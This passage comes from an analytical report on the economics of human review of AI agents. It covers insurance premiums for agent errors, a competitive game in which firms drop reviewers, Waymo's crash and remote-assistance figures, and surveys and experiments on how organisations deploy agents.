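In one example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. The database change accounts for nearly all the risk, because the agent makes it without a trial run. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of failure with $29,200 at stake, so the expected loss is $6,453. To this it adds $50 for administration, 5% of the expected loss (θ = 0.05) and 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (λ = 0.3), for a premium of $12,324. Few customers would pay that much, and most would do better to have someone check the change first, which the method can also recommend. The premium also looks too low, because the calculation uses an average of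 $18,327 for the worst 5% of cases. If more than a fifth of such jobs fail at an average cost of $29,200, the worst 5% must average at least that much. Using $29,200 instead would raise the premium to about $15,600.

The tests covered 25,000 simulated jobs and 1,000 real records of programming agents. Better pricing did not reduce losses, because a premium only changes who bears them, but selective review did. On the programming records, the method sent 18.8% of jobs for review and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same protection but intervened in 51.3% of jobs. A fixed rule that stopped every dangerous type of action intervened in 25.7% of jobs and left that average loss at about $5,000.

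The effect on whether insurance was worthwhile depended on the price of capital:

| Jobs | λ | Share worth insuring with no review | Share worth insuring with the best controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0 | 100.0% | 91.6% |
| Simulated | 1.0 | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Real programming records | 0 | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Real programming records | 0.3 | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Real programming records | 1.0 | 83.6% | 83.9% |

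Selective review makes about a sixth more of the simulated jobs worth insuring when capital is expensive, but it only adds expense when capital costs nothing. On the real programming records, the gain is at most 0.7 percentage points, probably because a programmer can undo most of what a coding agent does. The case for combining insurance with selective review therefore rests mainly on the simulation.

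The simulation favors the method because Xu and colleagues generated each agent's actions from its true chance of failure, with a little noise added, so the actions were bound to reveal the risk. This helps explain why the method's prices were off by only $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a single flat premium. A flat premium is also easy to beat, since insurers already charge a bank more than a small shop. On 5,000 real programming records, the risk score was only modestly better than chance at telling failures from successes. Given one of each, it would rank the failure as riskier about 64% of the time.

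The dollar amounts come from assumed scenarios, even for the real records. Experts left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their results can be used to rank policies but not to set actual premiums.

The simulated insurer also struggled to stay solvent. When λ, which sets how much it charged for large losses, was 1.0, premiums covered a period's claims and costs 79.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it charged nothing for large losses. It would still have needed outside capital about one time in five, and the higher premiums drove some customers away.

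Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar jobs. The refund agent could qualify if the shop kept good records and capped the agent's payments. An agent that takes on any task it is given, or sets new goals as it works, has no comparable history for estimating a premium. For such agents, they recommend waiting for narrower roles, explicit caps on losses or government involvement.

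## Competitive pressure to remove the human

A shop that can leave part of an error's cost with its suppliers already has a reason to drop human review. Competition adds another, because a firm that keeps its reviewers may lose customers to a cheaper rival. Firms can end up dropping review even when they would all earn more by keeping it.

### A game between two firms

Ash and Birch are two imaginary bookkeeping firms that check supplier statements for shops. Both use the agent from the earlier example, which costs $4 a statement and gets 98% right, and both pay $10 for a review that catches 90% of the errors. An undetected error costs $1,000. The firm pays $300 of this in compensation, and the supplier bears the other $700 because it is paid late or not at all.

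With review, each statement costs the firm $15.68, including redone work and compensation. Without review, it costs $10.00.

Each firm starts with 1,000 statements a month at $22 each. If Ash alone drops review, it can cut its price to $19 and still earn more per statement than before. Suppose the lower price wins it 400 of Birch's statements. If Birch then drops review too, both firms are selling the same agent's work without an employee's judgement. Clients have little besides price to compare, so the firms undercut each other until the price reaches $15.

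| Who reviews | Ash's monthly profit | Birch's monthly profit | Undetected errors | Loss to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms | $6,320 | $6,320 | 4 | $2,800 |
| Only Birch | $12,600 | $3,792 | 29 | $20,440 |
| Neither firm | $5,000 | $5,000 | 40 | $28,000 |

Ash and Birch each earn more without review, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns $1,320 a month less than if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Clients save $14,000 a month through lower prices, but suppliers lose an extra $25,200. Including Ash's and Birch's losses, the net loss is $13,840 a month.

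Margins shrink only if the price falls far enough. If it settled at $17, each firm would earn $7,000 and be better off than if both had kept review, while suppliers would still lose just as much. The firms would then have no reason to seek a remedy, so suppliers or a regulator would have to demand one.

### When review survives

Making the firms pay for more of the damage can reverse the result. Once an error costs a firm more than $616, the threshold for this agent, reviewing the agent's work is cheaper than not reviewing it, so Ash can't undercut Birch by dropping review.

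Clients can have the same effect by leaving. A client that sends ten statements a month brings in about $1,500 of profit over two years. If one undetected error in four drives such a client away, each error costs the firm an average of about $380 in lost business on top of the $300, which is enough to justify the review. If only one in ten does, it isn't enough. The threat also weakens as margins fall. At a profit of $5 a statement, the same client is worth $1,200, and losing one client for every four errors no longer quite justifies the review. Clients also have to hear about an error before they can leave over it, and they may not when suppliers suffer most of the harm.

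A shared standard works if a firm loses more than it gains by breaking it. Ash gains $6,280 a month by being the only firm without review, so if an auditor had an even chance of catching it each month, the fine would have to be more than $12,560. An informal understanding may hold if the firms watch each other. If Birch notices within a month and drops its own review, Ash gains $6,280 once, then loses $1,320 every month, which cancels the gain within five months. If Birch takes a year to notice, Ash stays ahead for almost five years after that. Birch is likely to be slow to notice, because outsiders can't easily see whether a reviewer reads the work or just approves it.

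### More competitors

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a similar trap with any number of firms. The harm in their model is lost spending rather than accidents. Workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less, so every firm in the industry sells less. A firm saves *s* by automating a task and destroys ℓ of spending, but with *N* firms in the industry it bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate set by *k*. The firm therefore automates this share of its tasks:

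(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

The share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is:

(*s* − ℓ)/*k*

In one of their illustrations, automating a task saves 70% of a wage and destroys spending worth 35% of a wage. If *k* equals one wage, the firms would do best collectively by automating 35% of tasks. Two competing firms would automate 52.5%, and seven would automate 65%. A monopolist would automate only 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of spending.

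Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that retraining would narrow the gap, a universal basic income would leave it unchanged, and only a tax on each automated task would close it. They also conclude that voluntary agreements fail. But firms in their model all choose at the same time and only once, so they can't retaliate later as Birch can.

Accidents differ from lost spending in who bears the harm. In the lost-spending model, a monopolist would hold back on automation because it would bear all the lost sales itself. A bookkeeping error mainly hurts suppliers, and a monopolist that paid $300 per error would still save $5.68 a statement by dropping human review. Breaking up or merging firms therefore wouldn't solve the accident problem.

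### The gain for a whole economy

Governments may also hesitate to limit autonomy if they think it would cost them growth. For the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated how much growth is at stake by comparing two extreme scenarios. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive, but people still do all the work. In "Agent World", agents also work and do research by themselves. With *K* for capital and *A* for the level of technology, output is:

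*K*^0.35 × [*A* × (human workers + ω × agents)]^0.65

Here ω is the number of human workers that one agent can match, and it ranges from 1 to 10. Tool World has no agents in this sense, so its growth depends on population size and on new ideas, which get harder to find. In Agent World, the number of agents rises with the stock of computing. The agents' output helps pay for more computing, which runs more agents, so population no longer limits the workforce.

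Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. The economy grew by an average of 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. The gap was 3.8 percentage points on average and 2.6 at the median. By 2045, the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times larger than Tool World's.

A typical run ended with a much smaller difference. Compounding the average growth rates over 20 years makes Agent World 2.1 times larger than Tool World, and using the median rates makes it 1.65 times larger. The average is higher because growth exploded in a few runs, some of which ended with an economy several orders of magnitude larger. For example, if nine runs in ten ended at 1.65 times and the tenth at 21 times, the average would be about 3.6. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because agents were scarce and not very productive.

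Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from how the model defines the two worlds. The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of computing can run, which varies by a factor of a thousand across the simulations. The model also assumes that agents can replace people in any job, that the economy adjusts without disruption, and that developers have solved the safety problems. Because of that last assumption, the 3.8 points leave out the losses that reviewers are there to prevent.

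Sytsma calculates that the safety benefits of staying in Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output to justify it, depending on how much a society dislikes risk. If we ignore risk aversion, a one-in-ten chance of losing 25 years of output to a disaster is an expected loss of 2.5 years, near the top of that range.

The model contains only one economy, so it can't predict how rival countries would behave, but its results suggest why a government might hurry. Making agents able to start multiplying themselves a year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's output at the median. An individual firm stands to gain much less. Ash drops review to save $5.68 on a statement, whether or not that makes the economy grow faster.

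### Speed where agents deal with agents

While a seller takes a minute to check an offer, the buyer's agent may accept another one. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought restaurant meals and contractors' services from other agents. Buyers accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. The order of the search results made little difference to the leading models, so a seller's main advantage came from replying first.

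Suppose AI agents for three plumbers quote for a job that would earn $40 in profit, and one plumber has an employee spend a minute checking each quote. The check costs 33 cents in wages. If the delay also cuts that plumber's chance of winning the job from one in three to one in 20, it costs more than $11 in expected profit. In such a market, speed would be a much stronger reason than wages to remove the human, as Gwern argued for high-frequency trading.

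Better market rules could weaken this pressure. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models a choice between hotels listed side by side. Five small models took the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, but the other 23 responded to differences between the hotels, and most of them weighed the price. The experiment didn't test offers that arrive at different times, but it suggests that a marketplace could reduce the reward for speed by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together. A seller such as a plumber could also do the checking in advance, by setting a minimum price and letting the agent quote freely above it.

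Agents can also work slowly. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent could start negotiating a holiday rental more than a year ahead and keep many negotiations open at once, because its time costs so little. That would leave a person plenty of time to approve the final deal. The number of deals may be a bigger problem than their speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that activity compounds as agents are added to a system, until people approve requests by reflex, and that this can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails.

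Changing the rules is easier when one company controls the market. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an open web of agents, which needs many companies and governments to agree on standards, with closed marketplaces run by a few large firms. The owner of a closed marketplace could impose a waiting period on every seller, or insure buyers against agents' mistakes. But it could also take a large share of the profits, and it might prefer to sell faster service. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI suppliers already offer quicker responses to customers who pay more. If every seller bought the faster agent, they would all pay more without winning any more business.

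### What developers gain from usage

A developer that charges by the token earns more when its customers' agents do more work, and a human approver limits that work. In an earlier example, an agent could check 100 statements a day but the shop's only reviewer could check 32. If the customer pays $4 for computing per statement, the developer earns $128 a day if the agent waits for the reviewer and $400 if it doesn't.

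This gives the developer a reason to replace human approval, but not to oppose checking in general. An AI checker also uses tokens, so the developer can charge for it. The developer also loses revenue if a shop stops using the agent after a bad accident. A flat fee changes the incentive, because extra use then costs the developer money. Shahidi and colleagues think advertising may pay for some agents, in which case a developer could profit from purchases that a careful person would have refused.

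Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and leave oversight almost entirely to users. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses and make an agent's work easier for reviewers to follow, and employers to rotate reviewers to keep them alert. But if only one developer added pauses, it would look slower than its rivals, which puts it in the same position as Ash and Birch. Buyers may not reward it either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work by itself.

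### What holds firms back

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Before a firm can remove reviewers, it may have to renegotiate contracts, reorganise its staff and satisfy its auditors. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, these obstacles raise *k*, and doubling *k* halves the share of tasks that firms automate. The obstacles probably delay the removal of reviewers more than they prevent it, because other firms can copy the first one that succeeds.

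Some customers will pay for human involvement. Human review adds $5.68 to Ash's cost per statement, so it could survive as a premium service if enough clients would pay that much more. Bookkeeping clients have little reason to, because suppliers bear most of the loss from errors, but patients have a strong reason to pay for review of a diagnosis, because they would suffer if it were wrong. Human effort can also be valuable for what it shows. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which are weaker evidence of an applicant's interest once agents can send them in bulk. A market for human review also needs customers who can tell whether the review was careful, because otherwise a firm can charge for careful review and do only a cursory one.

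Firms could agree to keep their human reviewers, but competition law makes that risky. If Ash and Birch made such an agreement, their clients would pay $22 a statement instead of $15. A competition authority might well treat the agreement as a cartel, because the higher price is easier to see than the losses that suppliers avoid.

AI developers also face antitrust risk when they discuss safety with one another. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said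 that safety work could go ahead without one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A law requiring review would avoid much of this difficulty, because each firm would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors. A large client could also require review in its contracts, and an insurer could charge more for unreviewed work, without Ash and Birch having to speak to each other.

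## Driver assistance and driverless taxis compared

Companies have sold both supervised and autonomous driving for years, and American regulators make them report crashes, so road transport offers better evidence than most industries. A driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. This is a human-on-the-loop system. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is an autonomous agent. Nobody sits at the wheel, although the car can signal a remote employee for help. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

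### What it costs to remove the driver

Suppose a taxi is on the road for 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, and its drivers earn $20 an hour. Driver assistance may make their work safer or less tiring, but the taxi firm still pays all their wages. A robotaxi has no driver to pay, but it adds other costs. The figures below are illustrative, apart from the number of cars per remote assistant, which is Waymo's.

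| Yearly cost per car | Taxi with driver assistance | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' wages | $112,000 | $0 |
| Driver-assistance option | $1,200 | $0 |
| Extra sensors and computers | $0 | $10,000 |
| Depot staff for cleaning and charging | $0 | $15,000 |
| Remote assistants | $0 | $4,100 |
| Total | $113,200 | $29,100 |

The robotaxi's total leaves out the cost of starting service in a city. Waymo first sends cars with human drivers to map the streets, then tests with specialists on board, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If mapping, testing and local management cost $20 million a year, the operator needs about 240 cars in the city to match the cost of ordinary taxis. Each robotaxi costs about twice as much as a taxi with a driver in a fleet of 100, and less than half as much in a fleet of 1,000.

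Waymo has city fleets both above and below that invented threshold. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). By September 2026, the company had over 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

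None of this shows whether Waymo makes a profit. Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of other young businesses, and El Español attributes Waymo's growth to large investment rounds and loans. One warning sign is that Waymo drives nearly half of its miles in California without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), even though it gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides there in September. If a mile costs $1 to drive and half are empty, Waymo has to earn $2 per passenger mile to break even. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between fares, so only part of this is a disadvantage of robotaxis.

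### Remote help on request

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Some of those cars would have been parked, so each assistant covered fewer than 43 on the road. At more than 400,000 rides a week, that is less than 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per ride, or about 59 cents at $20 an hour.

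Waymo's remote assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software needs help deciding how to proceed, it sends them a question and can accept or reject the answer. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used remote driving on public roads. Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. Tesla's remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph.

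The cost depends heavily on the number of remote staff. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since loosened the rule. In the example above, that ratio would raise the cost of remote staff to about $37,300 per car and the break-even fleet to about 390 cars.

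Older figures for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, look far worse, partly because they cover different groups of workers. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, counting its whole support workforce, and that staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo's ratio also looks less impressive when it includes everyone employed rather than only those on duty at one time. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 employees working 40 hours a week, or about one for every ten cars.

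How often the cars need help is still not public. When Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). The report also describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software was designed to reject dangerous advice but did not reject it in this case.

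### How often driverless cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The human rates come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate to allow for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

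The counts behind these percentages give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction. For serious crashes, it had about three where human drivers would have had 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for error in the human rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

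Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, they read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

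The two studies found similar overall reductions in injuries, but their estimates of how often human drivers crash differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's adjustments raise its figure, and Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area instead of the districts where Waymo drives most. Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's 90%, and they found only a 35% reduction in all crashes. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends on the benchmark, though human drivers do worse on both.

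Neither study settles whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. That is too few for a reliable comparison with Waymo unless the difference were very large.

Critics also object that the average driver is too low a standard, as in the Streetsblog headline *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is a good objection to calling the cars safe, but a weaker one to replacing taxis with them, because the relevant comparison there is with working taxi drivers. Waymo says no suitable public data exist for taxi drivers.

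*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data on 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims for Waymo were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones. This suggests that Waymo's advantage doesn't come from using modern cars with automatic braking, as some people think. However, part of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo cars driving without passengers. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

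Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in Infobae about totals that play down unusual failures and traffic jams. A robotaxi that blocks a street may delay hundreds of people without affecting the crash rate. A shop would make a similar mistake if it judged its refund agent only by wrong payments and ignored customers who couldn't get an answer.

### What a human supervisor would add

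Waymo's crash rate also shows how expensive it would be to put a supervisor back in the car. Each car drives about 190 miles a day, and there is one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, or one in about 7,900 days of driving. At $320 a day, a supervisor's wages for those days come to $2.5 million. If supervisors prevented half of the injury crashes, each one prevented would cost $5 million. Only about three of the 183 injury crashes were serious. Supervisors might prevent fewer than half, since 28 of the 64 cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were standing still before the crash.

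The calculation is different for a less reliable car, but supervision has its own weakness. If a system needs the driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles and travels at 30 mph, the driver has to watch for about 33 uneventful hours, during which automation bias can easily set in, and then react within a second or two.

Two fatal crashes show what can happen when the person supervising a car stops watching the road. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators found that the employee whose job was to watch the road had been looking at a phone. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, or 90 feet per second, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

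Such cases can't show whether driver assistance causes more crashes than it prevents. The federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and drivers choose when to switch a system on. If they mostly use it on motorways, a low crash rate may reflect easier roads. No study of supervised driving here matches the evidence on Waymo, so we can't conclude that removing the driver made driving safer. Waymo's cars also have different sensors and software from Tesla's, and keep to areas the company has mapped.

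### Who pays after a crash

When a supervised car crashes, the manufacturer can blame the driver. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the Florida crash. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld the verdict the following February, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). If $42.6 million was Tesla's 33% share, the full loss was about $129 million, and punitive damages raised the amount Tesla owed from a third of that loss to nearly twice it.

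Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, and dozens of similar cases are under way, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The company has appealed, and the appeal was pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. If the court overturns the punitive award, a manufacturer that relies on inattentive drivers will face much less legal risk.

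A robotaxi operator cannot blame a driver for a crash, because it runs the software, manages the car and chooses the route, while the passenger only picks a destination. Some manufacturers have accepted liability in advance. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would take full liability whenever its cars drove themselves. Such a promise costs less to keep if the cars do cause 92% fewer injury claims.

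An accident can also cost an operator far more than the damages it pays. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise stopped driverless service that month, and General Motors later abandoned the business. An operator that needs a permit and public trust has to include the possible loss of its whole service in the cost of an error, which is a strong reason to expand slowly.

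### What applies to software agents

Software agents have fixed costs too. If a shop spends $50,000 to connect a refund agent to its systems and test it, and saves $3 per case, it needs about 16,700 cases to recover the money. A retailer with 50,000 refund requests a month recovers it in ten days, while a shop with 500 takes nearly three years. The small shop may do better with a narrow tool, just as a small town may keep its taxi drivers.

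A shop could also limit its refund agent as Waymo limits its service areas, starting with domestic orders under $50 and adding other kinds of refund as the agent's record improves. It would need fresh evidence for each addition, because an agent that handles simple orders well may still handle disputed ones badly. Teoh and colleagues give the same warning about applying Waymo's results to new cities.

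Having the system ask for help only when it needs it could save more than either. If the refund agent asked an employee about one case in 20, and each answer took three minutes, it would need an average of nine seconds of staff time per case, instead of the minute required to approve every refund. This works only if the agent recognises the cases it can't handle, and the confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues tested were a poor guide. It is easier to detect that a car is physically stuck. But a car that stops in traffic creates a new danger, while a refund agent can safely stop and wait.

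Driving is too strict a standard for much office work because driving errors can physically harm people. A shop can tolerate a refund agent that makes a $60 mistake in one case in 200, but nobody would license a taxi that injured someone that often. The refund agent also doesn't need the kind of permit a driverless taxi does, and no regulator collects reports of its errors, so the public may never get evidence comparable to Waymo's crash record.

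Software also spreads much faster than cars. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, which gave the company years to find faults while few people were exposed to them. A software supplier can give a new agent to thousands of businesses in a day, along with any fault it contains. The supplier can get some of the benefit of a slow start by releasing each version to one customer in a hundred first, but waiting gives competitors time to sell their own agents.

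## What organisations have deployed and what it achieved

The evidence about office agents comes from surveys, company figures and a few experiments. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how firms run these agents. It is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, and it focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems already in use or on trial.

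### Less capability, more control

Of these deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The supplier-statement agent priced earlier takes about 60 steps.

In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers also set the order of the steps in advance. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but can't skip or add any, which makes the system closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow than to an autonomous agent. Other teams limited what the agent could change. One agent investigates software faults and writes a report, but only an engineer can modify the live system.

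A fixed sequence will fail on cases its designers didn't foresee, but its mistakes do less damage and are easier to trace to a particular step. Computing costs don't seem to explain the choice, because teams told Pan and colleagues that these costs were negligible next to the wages of doctors or senior engineers. Most teams bought the most capable models available and then restricted them, mainly for reliability. More of the surveyed developers named reliability as their top priority than any other problem.

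Pan and colleagues also asked how deployed agents are evaluated, and 74% of the 31 people who answered said they used human evaluation. The paper reports this as the share of agents that depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't show which one they relied on most. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%. Evaluation also includes testing during development, so the figure doesn't mean that a person approves three-quarters of agents' actions.

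About half of the respondents used an AI model to judge the agent's work, and all the interviewed teams that did this also had people judge it. Some teams sent an expert the answers with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of those with high scores. Without the random sample, reviewers would never see wrong answers that had high confidence scores.

The sample has serious limits. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network, asked for introductions to others, and recruited survey respondents through agent conferences, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study also looked mainly at deployments that had survived. Abandoned projects may have been just as tightly controlled, so the study can't show that tight control made the surviving ones succeed.

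The results are also old for this field. The fieldwork ran from April to November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Agents have improved a great deal since, and some of these firms have probably loosened their limits. But a better model doesn't automatically lead to more autonomy. One team had to keep an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke parts of the system that relied on the old one's behaviour.

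### How widely organisations use AI

National statistics on AI use rarely separate tools from agents. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Its definition includes speech recognition and text analysis, so a firm with one narrow tool counts the same as a firm with hundreds of agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that close to 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, but many of these people use it outside work.

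Anthropic's Economic Index, which is based on records of how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring delegation. It separates "augmentation", where a person works with the model, from "automation", where they hand the task over. In a sample from November 2025, augmentation was more common in the consumer product, while businesses that connected their own software to Claude leaned towards automation, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. The edition published in September 2025 had put the automated share of this business use at 77%.

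The index records how people make a request, not what happens to the answer, so the 77% of business use it counts as automation was not necessarily autonomous. The online shop's message classifier would count as automation, although an employee still decides whether to pay.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the collaborative share of consumer use rose slightly in February 2026, and that experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than others to just give Claude an instruction. Use is therefore not simply moving from collaboration to automation. But programming was moving out of the consumer product at the same time, so part of the change may come from programmers who now delegate their work elsewhere.

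Suppliers' surveys of their own customers are weaker evidence. Shinde reports in *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* that Anthropic asked 9,700 Claude users about their work, and more than 35% expected AI to be able to handle most of it within a year. The survey doesn't measure what these enthusiasts' employers have deployed.

### Programming and AI research

In an early 2025 experiment, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and allowed AI on a random selection of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards still thought it had made them 20% faster, so an employer that relied on their impressions would have paid for a tool that slowed them down.

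Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people another reason not to take part. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken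 them. The old result is therefore out of date, but the new data are too unreliable to provide an updated figure.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own staff, reports that the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

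This increase may have changed the agent from wasting the researcher's time to saving it. Suppose checking the agent's work takes 27% as long as doing the task, as it did for the experts in GDPval, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. The agent then saves time only if it succeeds on more than 27% of tasks. On a three-hour task, a 23% success rate makes the researcher about 4% slower than working alone, and a 46% success rate makes them 19% faster. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth supervising, even if it is too unreliable to do important work unchecked.

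Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. They did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar adds that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

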